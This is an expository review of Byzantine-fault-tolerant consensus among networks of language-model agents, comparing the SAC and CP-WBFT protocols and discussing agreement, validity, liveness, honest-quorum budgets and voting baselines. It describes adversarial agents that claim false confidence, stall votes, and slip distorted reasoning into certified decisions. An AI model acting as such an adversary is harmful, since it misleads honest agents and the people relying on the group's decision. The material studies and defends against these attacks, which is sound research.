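Lee and colleagues designed SAC to avoid a weakness of CP-WBFT, in which agents trust the confidence that their neighbours report. In SAC, the receiver judges each answer, so a sender cannot raise its standing by claiming to be certain. SAC also has no leader. In their earlier abstract, in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, Lee and colleagues object to both leaders and reported confidence because an adversary can exploit them.

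The user chooses a number F, the most bad neighbours that a strong agent should have to cope with, and a number of rounds. Each agent then goes through these steps:

1. It answers the question alone and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right.
2. It sends its current answer to all its neighbours.
3. It scores every answer it receives on the same scale, using its own model.
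4. It looks at the neighbours whose answers scored strictly below its own, and drops the lowest of them, up to F.
5. It reads the remaining answers, sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its current answer if it believes that answer is correct.
6. It scores its new answer and returns to step 2.

In these experiments, the agent's answer after six rounds is final. The name "self-anchored" fits step 4, where the agent's score for its own answer determines which neighbours it may drop.

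One question is how many even divisors 252 has. The right answer is 12, and the common mistake is 18. The example below uses invented scores to show how the filter might work for two of the agents in a complete network of seven with F = 3.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer and score | 12 (0.8) | 18 (0.7) |
| Strong neighbours | three send 12 (0.8 each) | four send 12 (0.5 each) |
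| Weak neighbours | two send 18 (0.4 each) | one sends 18 (0.7) |
| Adversary | 50 (0.1) | 50 (0.1) |
| Dropped | 18, 18, 50 | 50, 12, 12 |
| Kept | 12, 12, 12 | 18, 12, 12 |

The strong agent drops all three wrong answers. The weak agent mistakenly drops two correct ones. Because it can drop only three answers, two copies of the right answer still reach the next step, though the agent may ignore them.

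The outcome depends on the quality of the scores. The scoring prompt includes a warning that up to F answers may be malicious, and instructions to solve the problem step by step before judging but reply with only a single number. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo do not reason privately before they reply, so a reply limited to one number leaves them no room to write out a solution before judging. The program records the first number in the reply, or 0.5 if it finds none.

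Scoring also costs money. With n agents and T rounds, SAC needs

n(1 + 2T)

model calls per question: each agent makes one call for its first answer, then one for scoring and one for rewriting in every round. Seven agents and six rounds take 7 × 13 = 91 calls, against seven calls if the agents simply answer alone. The total does not depend directly on the number of neighbours, because an agent scores all the answers it has received in one call. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts still become longer and slower to process as neighbours are added.

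### The filter behind SAC

The filter comes from a method for numbers in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). The paper studied networks in which each member holds a value, such as a sensor reading, and all normal members should converge on a common one. Each member has access only to its neighbours' values and has no information about the rest of the network. In each step, it discards up to F values above its own and up to F below it, then takes a weighted average of the remaining values, including its own.

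If at most F neighbours misbehave, every value that survives the filter lies between the normal members' lowest and highest values. The normal members' values therefore stay within their starting range, whatever the shape of the network. An adversary can still pull the group to any point inside that range, which is acceptable for sensor readings that lie close together.

With answers to a maths problem, however, 18 is no more extreme than 12 in any useful sense, and their average, 15, is wrong. SAC therefore orders the answers by score and drops only the lowest-scoring ones. This makes the filter usable for text, but it replaces an indisputable ordering with a model's judgement.

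### Robustness on a small network

A filter that removes messages can cut a group off from the rest of the network. LeBlanc and colleagues show this with eight members in two groups of four. Within each group, everyone exchanges values with everyone else. Each member also has two neighbours in the other group:

| Member | Neighbours in the other group |
|---|---|
| A1 | B1, B2 |
| A2 | B2, B3 |
| A3 | B3, B4 |
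| A4 | B4, B1 |

Suppose all the A members hold 0, all the B members hold 10, and F = 2. A1 receives three zeros from its own group and two tens from the other. It discards the two tens as extreme and stays at 0. The other members likewise discard the values from the opposite group, so no member ever changes its value, although none is faulty. The network still looks well connected by the usual standard, because tolerating two faulty members requires a connectivity above four, and splitting this network requires removing five members.

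Adding a link between A1 and B3 would end this stalemate. A1 would receive three tens, discard two and keep one. With equal weights, its new value would be (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 2.

LeBlanc and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If the filter removes up to F messages, the network should be (F + 1)-robust, so that at least one outside message gets through to one of the two groups. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that this flow of new information prevents a standoff like the one above. The eight-member network is only 2-robust, but F = 2 requires a 3-robust network.

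The main experiments with SAC use seven agents and F = 3, so the network must be 4-robust. This is the highest robustness possible with seven agents, because if they are split into groups of three and four, an agent in the group of three has at most four neighbours outside its group, and an agent in the group of four has at most three.

Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, designed the MERG network to reach this maximum with the fewest links. The seven-agent version has five agents that all exchange messages with one another and two more that each exchange messages with four of those five. It has 18 links, compared with 21 in the complete network.

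This limits what the experiments can show about the shape of a network. Lee and colleagues compare MERG with the complete network and a random one, which they first check is 4-robust. A 4-robust network of seven needs at least 18 links, so the random network must have between 18 and 21. The number of links therefore differs by at most three across the three networks. Chains, stars and trees, on which Zheng and colleagues found the largest differences, are not 4-robust. Every network in the comparison is, so the comparison cannot show how much SAC would lose without the required robustness.

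### What the two properties guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of SAC on an (F + 1)-robust network in which no strong agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours.

The first property concerns the scores of the answers that agents keep after filtering. Each agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer, because robustness gives it at least F + 1 neighbours and it drops at most F. It keeps an answer, good or bad, only if it scores that answer at least as high as some strong agent's answer.

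That minimum may be low. If a strong agent misjudges one correct answer and scores it 0.1, a false answer that scores 0.1 also meets the standard. For weak agents, even this guarantee can fail. Suppose a weak agent scores its own answer at 0.2, an adversary's at 0.3 and every strong agent's at 0.9. SAC drops only answers that score below the agent's own, so the weak agent keeps the adversary's answer even though it scores far below the strong agents' answers.

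The second property is that even if every agent drops F incoming messages, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, so the network cannot split into groups that receive nothing from each other.

The strong agents need not stay connected among themselves, although Lee and colleagues infer that they do. In a complete network of seven with F = 3, each strong agent has three strong neighbours and could drop all three. If all four strong agents did so, each would hear only from the two weak agents and the adversary, and the network as a whole would still satisfy the second property. Strong agents running on the same model would rarely score one another badly enough for this to happen, but nothing besides the scores prevents it.

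Neither property depends on the answer being right. If most agents give 18 a high score, SAC can filter correctly, keep the network connected and spread 18, whether or not it is right. The properties don't guarantee agreement either. In the setting of LeBlanc and colleagues, agreement is guaranteed despite Byzantine members if and only if the normal members form an (F + 1)-robust network among themselves. Four strong agents can form at most a 2-robust network, and F = 3 would require a 4-robust one. The evidence that SAC preserves ability therefore has to come from the experiments.

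### SAC against CP-WBFT

Most of the networks have four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary sends a stored answer that the weak model gave to an unrelated question. When the network uses CP-WBFT, the adversary also claims a confidence of 1.0.

The maths questions come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Lee and colleagues took 100 from the second-hardest of its five levels. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and AIME 2025 and HMMT-25 are harder competition sets. Commonsense170k contains everyday questions, such as whether the Statue of Liberty is in New Jersey, and the researchers used 30 of them. The last row averages results on five other sets of general reading and reasoning questions, with 50 questions from each. The table gives the range of gains across the networks tested, in percentage points.

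| Questions | CP-WBFT gain | SAC gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −8.7 to −17.5 | +0.4 to +3.0 |
| MATH-500 | −2.8 to −11.1 | +5.4 to +6.5 |
| AIME 2025 | −39.5 to −61.9 | −1.0 to −2.8 |
| HMMT-25 | −51.4 | −3.8 |
| Commonsense170k | −32.4 to −54.7 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Five further sets, average | −16.5 to −26.1 | +3.2 to +3.9 |

SAC does best on every row, often by a wide margin. The most demanding run, on HMMT-25, had three adversaries and four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. In that run, H-Majority was 10% under CP-WBFT and 93.3% under SAC.

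The comparison favours SAC in one respect, because the adversary reports a false confidence of 1.0, and CP-WBFT relies on reported confidence while SAC does not use it. SAC relies instead on its agents' ability to judge answers. An adversary that argued well for a plausible wrong answer would test that ability more directly than one that sends the answer to a different question.

### Whether the strong agents kept their ability

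A positive gain does not establish containment, because the improvement may come from the weak agents. The figures for each group show where it occurred. On MATH, the strong model was GPT-4o-mini and the weak model was GPT-3.5-turbo. On Commonsense170k, they were GPT-5 and GPT-4o, respectively.

| Questions and network | Strong, CP-WBFT | Strong, SAC | Weak, CP-WBFT | Weak, SAC | H-Majority, CP-WBFT / SAC |
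|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, MERG | 79→48% | 77→80% | 25→58% | 22→26% | 38% / 79% |
| MATH, complete | 81→50% | 81→78% | 23→49% | 26→34% | 49% / 78% |
| MATH, random | 80→41% | 81→77% | 25→42% | 25→38% | 42% / 78% |
| Commonsense170k, MERG | 83→39% | 83→78% | 77→52% | 73→77% | 26.7% / 80.0% |
| Commonsense170k, complete | 85→17% | 83→82% | 72→17% | 77→80% | 16.7% / 83.3% |
| Commonsense170k, random | 83→23% | 84→78% | 75→25% | 73→75% | 23.3% / 76.7% |

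Under CP-WBFT, the strong agents lost between 31 and 68 percentage points. Under SAC, they gained three points in one network and lost between one and six in the other five. SAC therefore prevented most of the damage, but by the strict standard that honest agents should end no worse than they began, it succeeded for strong agents in only one of the six networks. Lee and colleagues call these losses minor, which is fair compared with those under CP-WBFT. With a sample of 30 questions, a difference of a few points may also be due to chance.

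Two of SAC's positive gains on MATH came despite losses among the strong agents. In the random network, the gain was +1.7 because the weak agents rose by 13 points while the strong agents fell by four. SAC's results, like those of CP-WBFT, therefore need to be read with separate figures for strong and weak agents.

The HMMT-25 group had no weak agents. Its adversaries answer unrelated questions, so they have almost no correct answers to lose, and the −3.8 change must come from the strong agents. A vote among the strong agents was still right on 93.3% of the problems. That might satisfy someone who can collect the votes, but the owner of a single agent has lost a little accuracy. On AIME 2025, too, SAC limited the losses but did not raise accuracy.

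The pattern reversed on the five further sets, which used small open-weight models. Strong agents ran on Qwen3-4B, and weak ones ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Under SAC, the strong agents rose from 70% to 77% in every network, while the weak ones fell from 67% to between 64% and 66%. Lee and colleagues conclude that SAC improves weak agents in all networks, but this holds only for the commercial models and not for these averages.

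The appendix repeats the comparison on the full versions of the five sets, where SAC's advantage is smaller. Averaged over the sets, the published gains range from +1.1 to +2.0 for SAC and from −7.0 to −12.0 for CP-WBFT, depending on the network. The gains also vary a great deal between sets, as the results for the complete network show.

| Full question set | CP-WBFT gain | SAC gain | Strong agents under SAC |
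|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −15.8 | +7.5 | 51→64% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | −7.3 | +2.3 | 30→34% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | −12.5 | +0.9 | 42→44% |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | −24.2 | −0.1 | 79→79% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −0.4 | −0.6 | 61→61% |

On BoolQ, the two protocols perform about equally. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so an adversary that answers a different question will often be right by accident, and its claim of full confidence does less harm. On RTE with SAC, the strong agents' accuracy stayed level in the complete network but fell from 80% to 75% in MERG. MERG's three missing links might explain the drop, though on the MATH problems, which were run with other models, the strong agents ended slightly higher in MERG than in the complete network.

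### Changing the mix and the size of the group

To test whether SAC tolerates more adversaries, Lee and colleagues kept the four strong agents and replaced the weak ones with adversaries, one at a time. They used 30 MATH problems and the same three networks. The ranges show how results varied across the three networks.

| Adversaries / weak agents | CP-WBFT gain | SAC gain | CP-WBFT H-Majority | SAC H-Majority |
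|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | −10.4 to −24.8 | +3.8 to +7.6 | 36.7–46.7% | 86.7–96.7% |
| 2 / 1 | −16.7 to −21.5 | +3.4 to +5.7 | 40.0–43.3% | 83.3–90.0% |
| 3 / 0 | −14.7 to −18.6 | +0.4 to +4.8 | 50.0–60.0% | 83.3–93.3% |

SAC had a positive gain in all nine cases. Lee and colleagues note that its results do not steadily worsen as adversaries are added, and they connect this with the robustness of the networks. They count weak agents as Byzantine too, so the number of Byzantine agents is always three and F = 3 covers every row.

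CP-WBFT has its highest H-Majority with three adversaries, although one would expect a heavier attack to lower it. One reason may be that the voters differ between rows, with four strong and two weak agents voting when there is one adversary but only the four strong agents when there are three. Removing weak voters can raise H-Majority even if the protocol doesn't protect any agent better. The metric is therefore fair for comparing two protocols on the same group, but poor for comparing groups with different members.

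A second test used nine agents (six strong, two weak and one adversary), again with F = 3 and 30 MATH problems. It added a preferential-attachment network, which starts with a fully connected core of seven agents and connects each of the other two agents to four agents in that core.

| Network of nine | CP-WBFT gain | SAC gain | CP-WBFT H-Majority | SAC H-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERG | −26.7 | +2.2 | 23.3% | 90.0% |
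| Complete | −32.3 | +1.8 | 33.3% | 86.7% |
| Preferential attachment | −20.7 | +3.0 | 26.7% | 90.0% |
| Random | −12.6 | −2.2 | 43.3% | 86.7% |

Lee and colleagues take these results as a sign that SAC extends to larger groups without adjustment. But nine agents is only slightly more than seven, and the larger group is also an easier test because six of its nine agents are strong, compared with four of seven. CP-WBFT still lost accuracy in all four networks, so one dishonest agent can do a lot of harm even when two-thirds of the agents are strong.

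SAC's user has to set F before the run without knowing which agents are Byzantine. A higher F requires more links and can require more agents. The maximum robustness of n agents is n/2, rounded up, so tolerating four Byzantine neighbours takes at least nine agents. Lee and colleagues also assume that the links stay the same throughout a run and that every question has one correct answer. If a group had to choose among several acceptable plans, the honest agents' accuracy could not be measured.

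## The case for measuring agreement, validity and termination

A group choosing among several acceptable plans can still fail if its members settle on different plans or never settle at all. To assess fault tolerance in distributed computing, researchers ask whether the honest members all reach the same admissible value and whether they reach it in time.

Suppose several agents each control a copy of one database. If half of them apply a change and half reject it, the copies no longer match, however accurate the agents are on average. Average accuracy doesn't measure how often agents disagree, because agents with the same average may make the same mistakes and always agree, or make different ones and often disagree.

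Accurate group output can also hide disagreement among the agents. When CP-WBFT had an RA of 100% with only two of seven agents right, all seven were following the protocol, so the network violated agreement on every question.

Termination is a liveness property, meaning it requires that something eventually happens. It needs to be measured separately from agreement and validity, because a group that never decides can't violate either of them.

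### The number game

Berdoz and colleagues tested agreement by itself with their number game, in which no answer is better than another. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and in every round it sends all the others a number and a short justification. A run has three possible outcomes:

- Valid consensus: the group votes to stop, and all honest agents hold the same number, which one of them had at the start.
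- Invalid consensus: the group votes to stop, but the honest agents hold different numbers or a number that none of them started with.
- No consensus: fifty rounds pass without enough votes to stop.

The researchers first ran the game 600 times without adversaries, using agents that ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open-weight models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid consensus. A simple program would succeed every time, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

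| What varied | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Model | 15.8% with Qwen3-8B, 67.4% with Qwen3-14B |
| Group size | 46.6% with 4 agents, 33.3% with 16 |
| Prompt (Qwen3-14B only) | 59.1% if it mentions possible traitors, 75.4% if it does not |

The paper describes twelve settings with 25 runs each, which makes 300 runs, so it is unclear how many runs stand behind each percentage.

There were no traitors under either prompt, but mentioning them lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points and roughly doubled the time to converge. This suggests that making agents distrust their neighbours, which makes them harder to mislead, may also make it harder for them to agree.

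Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. The success rate collapsed with just one adversary. Invalid consensus remained rare, and most failures were timeouts, in which the group reached no decision.

The stopping rule made it easier for the adversaries to prolong the game. Stopping takes two thirds of all votes, and the adversaries' instructions recommended voting to continue. With one adversary among nine agents, six of the eight honest agents have to vote to stop. With four adversaries among twelve, all eight honest agents have to, so the game continues if even one of them doesn't.

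The honest agents' prompt may have added to the problem. One line required *all* agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed the first line would wait for an adversary that did not intend to agree. The timeout rate therefore reflects the rules and the prompt as well as the models' ability to coordinate.

### Failures where agreement is possible

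Anand and Pappas asked whether such groups fail only where classical theory allows them to. They put 15 honest agents in a complete network and added adversaries, some pushing towards 0 and others towards 50. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and received only the previous round's numbers. With 15 honest agents and f adversaries, the classical condition is

15 + f ≥ 3f + 1,

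which holds for up to seven adversaries.

The prompted agents often failed even within that range. The researchers then had a program remove the f highest and f lowest numbers before each agent read the rest. This filter, which is related to the one behind SAC, brought agreement close to 100%. The table gives the share of runs in which all honest agents ended on the same number, with ten runs per entry. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

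| Temperature | No adversaries | 2 adversaries | 2, with trimming | 4 adversaries | 4, with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Percentages from ten runs are noisy, which is probably why four adversaries appear to do less harm than two at a temperature of 0.5. The effect of trimming, however, is much too large to be noise. Without trimming, groups facing six or nine adversaries agreed in at most one run in ten, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

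Trimming also helped in ten runs without adversaries, where removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised agreement from 60% to 100%. This leaves about three of the fifteen numbers, all from the middle of the range, and in a complete network every agent reads almost the same three. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the agents an easier choice.

The filter was well suited to these adversaries because they proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade it by staying within the honest agents' range. The filter added little on a less densely linked network where the honest agents already agreed most of the time.

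### Two meanings of "valid consensus"

Both papers report how often a group reaches "valid consensus", but they define it differently. Anand and Pappas require only that all honest agents hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Their agents do not vote to stop.

| State of the honest agents at the end | Berdoz and colleagues | Anand and Pappas |
|---|---|---|
| All hold 20, and the group has voted to stop | Valid | Valid |
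| All hold 25, and the group has voted to stop | Invalid | Valid |
| All hold 20, but too few agents have voted to stop | No consensus | Valid |
| They hold different numbers at the deadline | No consensus | Invalid |

The second definition of "valid consensus" covers agreement but not validity or the agents' own decision to stop. An adversary that persuaded every honest agent to answer 50 would still produce "valid consensus" under this definition. The near-100% success of trimming therefore could not be compared directly with the 41.6% in the other game even if both had used the same models.

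### Liveness as a measure

The simplest measure of liveness is the share of runs that finish before a deadline. This share depends on the deadline, so it helps to know whether the unfinished runs were still making progress. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, examined this question in a game where 36 agents must all choose red or all choose blue within 50 rounds. Half of them earn more if the group settles on red and half if it settles on blue, but nobody earns anything without unanimity. Most successful games ended within 30 rounds, and the failed games had typically stalled by then, so a later deadline would have changed little.

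Consensus in this game also depends heavily on the model. Six older open models reached it in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, did so in 129 of 180, or 72%, although it played under only some of the conditions. It still failed in every game on a network of small, tightly knit cliques when the agents could see their neighbours' colours but not send messages. The low rates in the number game are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but a stronger model doesn't remove the effect of the network.

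The number of rounds is also a poor guide to waiting time. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three commercial models together on competition maths problems in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*. The fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6, so a protocol that waits for every model takes about 64 times as long per round as the fastest model alone.

Stopping at the first majority would save time, but the majority may not last. If three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, one of the two that answered 17 may then read the third agent's reasoning, notice its own mistake and switch, making 13 the majority. Ruan and colleagues designed Aegean, a protocol that stops once enough agents agree and the agreement has proved stable. It reduced average latency by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5% of the methods they compared it with. They assume that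 a faulty agent falls silent, so the result does not cover agents that lie.

Adversaries can cause the longest delays in protocols with a leader, who proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. A hostile leader wastes the round, and the group has to start again under a new leader. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, designed DecentLLMs to avoid these delays. Worker agents answer separately, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A hostile minority cannot easily move this point far. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

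The latency of DecentLLMs stayed at about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile, while the latency of two leader-based protocols rose almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents. Jo and Park simulated the leader-based protocols in the worst case, where the hostile agents take the lead one after another, so the comparison is little evidence of the typical delay.

Jo and Park measured answer quality separately, on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. For the two voting methods, they ranked the workers' answers by quality and assumed, without having agents vote, that the leader would propose the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, this is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under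 the majority rule. The gap would be smaller if the leader proposed a better answer.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A group can satisfy the classical requirements while agreeing on a wrong answer, which is a serious objection to relying on those requirements when questions have right answers. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents debated 1,963 questions on which they initially disagreed. By the third round, they had unanimously adopted a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%), all of which a measure of agreement would count as successes.

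Agreement before any discussion can be just as misleading. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight answers matched in the first round. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three standard question sets, and 79.0% were wrong on a fourth set written to be much harder.

One reason to measure validity as well as agreement is that models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance explains some of this overlap, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. But the errors were correlated enough that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

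Ruan and colleagues accept that classical validity is too weak here, since it allows a group to adopt the answer of its weakest agent. They instead require any output to be at least as good as the best answer that some majority of the agents would have produced individually. This definition accounts for answer quality, but the agents cannot access the function that ranks the answers. To check the requirement, a researcher needs an answer key, as with the accuracy measures.

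### The Honest Quorum Problem

Another response is to treat shared mistakes as a kind of fault and allow for them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a proposal to give a service account write access to a live computer system. Several agents examine the same evidence, follow the voting rules and honestly sign their approval, but the change breaks a security rule and the system carries it out. The paper proves that no rule based on counting votes can prevent this without either an outside check on the proposal or a limit on how many honest agents make the same mistake.

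Besides f, the number of adversaries, they use two budgets:

- *e*, for shared wrong endorsements, is the largest number of honest agents expected to approve the same bad proposal.
- *u*, for unusable votes, is the largest number of honest agents expected to withhold a usable approval from a good proposal. They may reject it, abstain, reply too late or send something the system cannot read.

Each budget comes with a small probability, chosen in advance, that the true number will exceed it. Average accuracy does not determine *e*. Suppose seven honest agents each approve 10% of bad proposals. A bad proposal can collect seven approvals from them if they all approve the same 10%, but only one if no two agents approve the same proposal.

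Let N be the number of agents and q the number of approvals a proposal needs. He and Yu derive three conditions.

q > f + e

A bad proposal can collect f approvals from adversaries and e from honest agents, so q must be higher than their sum.

2q − N > f

Any two groups of q agents share at least 2q − N members. If 2q − N is more than f, at least one shared member is honest. An honest agent never approves two conflicting proposals, so the network cannot pass both.

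q ≤ N − f − u

The adversaries may refuse to vote and u honest votes may be unusable, so the remaining votes must suffice to pass a good proposal.

If e and u are both zero, a q that meets all three conditions exists only when N > 3f, the classical bound. He and Yu illustrate the general case with invented budgets for two seven-agent groups, each with one adversary.

| | Seven copies of one model | Seven agents from three model families |
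|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong endorsements, e | 5 | 2 |
| Unusable votes, u | 2 | 1 |
| To block bad proposals | q > 6 | q > 3 |
| To prevent conflicting decisions | q > 4 | q > 4 |
| To pass good proposals | q ≤ 4 | q ≤ 5 |
| Values of q that work | none | 5 |

Both groups easily satisfy the classical bound, which requires only four agents. But no approval threshold works for the copies, because the threshold must be seven to block their shared mistakes, and a good proposal may get only four approvals.

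The same reasoning applies to the question about the even divisors of 252, where three strong agents answer 12 while two weak agents and two adversaries answer 18. If the group requires five approvals, as it must under the second condition with two adversaries, neither answer passes. RA would count this as a failure, just like an output of 18, although anyone about to act on the answer may well prefer no decision to a wrong one.

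Estimating e is difficult because it depends on the models, the prompts and the kind of proposal, and because measuring how often many agents fail together takes a large number of cases with known answers. He and Yu describe how to do this but have not yet measured a real group. They also warn against assuming that different models make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' work, supports the warning. Judges from different providers made errors about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

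### What a certificate of agreement decides

A group can record its decision in a certificate, a set of signatures large enough that some must come from honest agents. If the certificate covers only the verdict, two groups with incompatible reasons for the same verdict leave the same record. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify the reasons as well. In their main tests, ten agents, including two adversaries, judged whether the evidence supported a climate claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

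Their protocol has three outcomes. If at least 2f + 1 agents give the same verdict for similar reasons, the certificate covers the verdict and a numerical summary of the reasons. If enough agents share a verdict but not their reasons, the certificate covers only the verdict. Otherwise the group makes no decision.

A certificate establishes that honest agents who check the record will find the same decision, and that at least f + 1 of the signers were honest. If it covers reasons, the protocol's design also keeps the summary within a fixed distance of the reasons the honest signers gave. The certificate does not establish whether most honest agents favoured the decision.

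Xu and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their own tests. Five honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two adversaries also voted "support", creating a five-five tie, and the protocol's tie-breaking rule put "support" first. The group therefore issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict.

Requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote prevents this attack, and it resulted in one fewer decision in fifty tasks. The lead must exceed f to guarantee that the winning verdict is always the one that leads among the honest agents. This stronger guarantee reduces liveness. With two adversaries, it requires a lead of at least three, and the share of tasks with a decision fell from 90% to 72%. When the adversaries could read the honest messages before writing their own, the share fell from 92% to 64%.

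Even this guarantee concerns only what the honest agents believed, and their leading verdict differed from the reference answer on 14 of the 50 claims. The certified reasons can also be bad. In a pilot with ten claims, adversaries gave the same verdict as the honest agents but supported it with distorted reasoning. Some of that reasoning entered the certified record every time. The check for similar reasons did not keep it out because the honest agents' reasons varied so much.

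### What each kind of measure misses

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) scored accuracy and agreement separately on the same runs. The agents were GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, and none were adversarial. Each agent knew one fact about the coming week and estimated how many workers a business would need in three roles. The group's answer was the median estimate for each role. Gao called a run accurate if every median was within one worker of the answer implied by all the facts together, and said the agents agreed if their estimates for each role were within one worker of one another.

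In the harder of two tasks, six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Each row covers 240 runs.

| What the agents shared | Accurate and agreeing | Accurate only | Agreeing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates with explanations | 38.3% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 28.3% |
| Estimates alone | 0.4% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 83.8% |

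Scoring only accuracy would pass 72 runs with explanations in which the agents still disagreed, while scoring only agreement would pass 37 runs without explanations in which they had settled on a wrong answer. The result also depended on when accuracy was measured. Of the 193 runs with explanations that were accurate at some point, 37 later lost that accuracy at least once, though some recovered it.

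| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy and gain (IAA, FAA, BFTI) | How often individual agents are right, and how this changes | Whether the agents hold the same answer, and whether they make the same mistakes |
| Round-level accuracy (RA) | Whether the group's output is right | Whether the members hold that answer, and whether a failure was a wrong output or none |
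| Honest-majority success (H-Majority) | Whether a vote of the honest agents is right | Whether the outvoted honest agents will act on a different answer |
| Agreement | Whether all honest agents hold the same answer | Whether that answer is right or admissible |
| Validity | Whether the shared answer meets a fixed rule | Whether it is right, unless the rule tests for this |
| Termination and latency | Whether the group decides, and how soon | Whether the decision is right, and whether it will last if agents can still revise their answers |

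## The case for comparing against agents that do not communicate

A protocol can do well on every measure described so far and still be unnecessary. Suppose a group ends more accurate than it began, and its honest agents all hold the right answer. A vote on the agents' initial answers, or asking each agent the same question twice, might have done just as well with far less computation. On this view, researchers cannot attribute the gain in accuracy to the protocol until they know what the same agents achieve without communicating.

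Initial accuracy is a weak baseline because it measures agents after only one attempt. After six rounds, an agent has read its neighbours' messages, but it has also had six more attempts at the question. Attributing the whole gain in accuracy to communication ignores any effect of the extra attempts.

### Three comparisons

| Comparison | What the agents do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | Each answers once, and a count picks the output | That the benefit came from having several answers |
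| Second attempt | Each answers again without reading any peer's message | That the benefit came from trying again |
| Best single agent | The most capable agent answers alone | That the group only approached what one member could already do |

Suppose five agents each answer two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 68.3% of the time. If the agents exchange answers and all adopt the most common one, their average accuracy rises by 8.3 percentage points, even though no agent has judged an argument. A majority vote on their initial answers would give the same result without any communication.

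The vote is the natural comparison for RA and H-Majority, and the second attempt is the natural comparison for the final accuracy of individual agents. Researchers can also use the best single agent for either comparison, but they have to choose it by its scores on other questions, because the top scorer on the test questions may have done well partly by luck.

Both groups should also get the same number of model calls. A fair test of SAC would give the voters the same 91 calls per question, for example by letting each of the seven agents answer 13 times.

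A vote on first answers also limits what adversaries can do. Each controls only its own vote, so f adversaries can spoil only the questions on which the right answer leads by f votes or fewer among the honest agents. Once agents read one another's messages, a single adversary can change several votes. Someone still has to count the votes, which every agent in a complete network can do without another model call, although an adversary can send different votes to different agents.

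### Debate against a vote

Researchers often call the exchange of answers and reasons "multi-agent debate". In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on seven question sets, using groups of five copies of one model. They tried three communication patterns, each with two, three and five rounds, for a total of nine debate settings per model.

| Average accuracy over seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
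|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate settings | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than a single agent but worse than the vote. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the improvement that others had credited to debate.

The gap between the vote and debate varied by task and model. With Qwen, the vote's lead came from two maths sets. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the best overall debate setting scored 76%. On the other five sets, that debate setting averaged 70.3% and the vote averaged 69.1%. With Llama, the vote beat all nine debate settings on five of the seven sets. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and debate scored within 1.6 points of each other on four sets.

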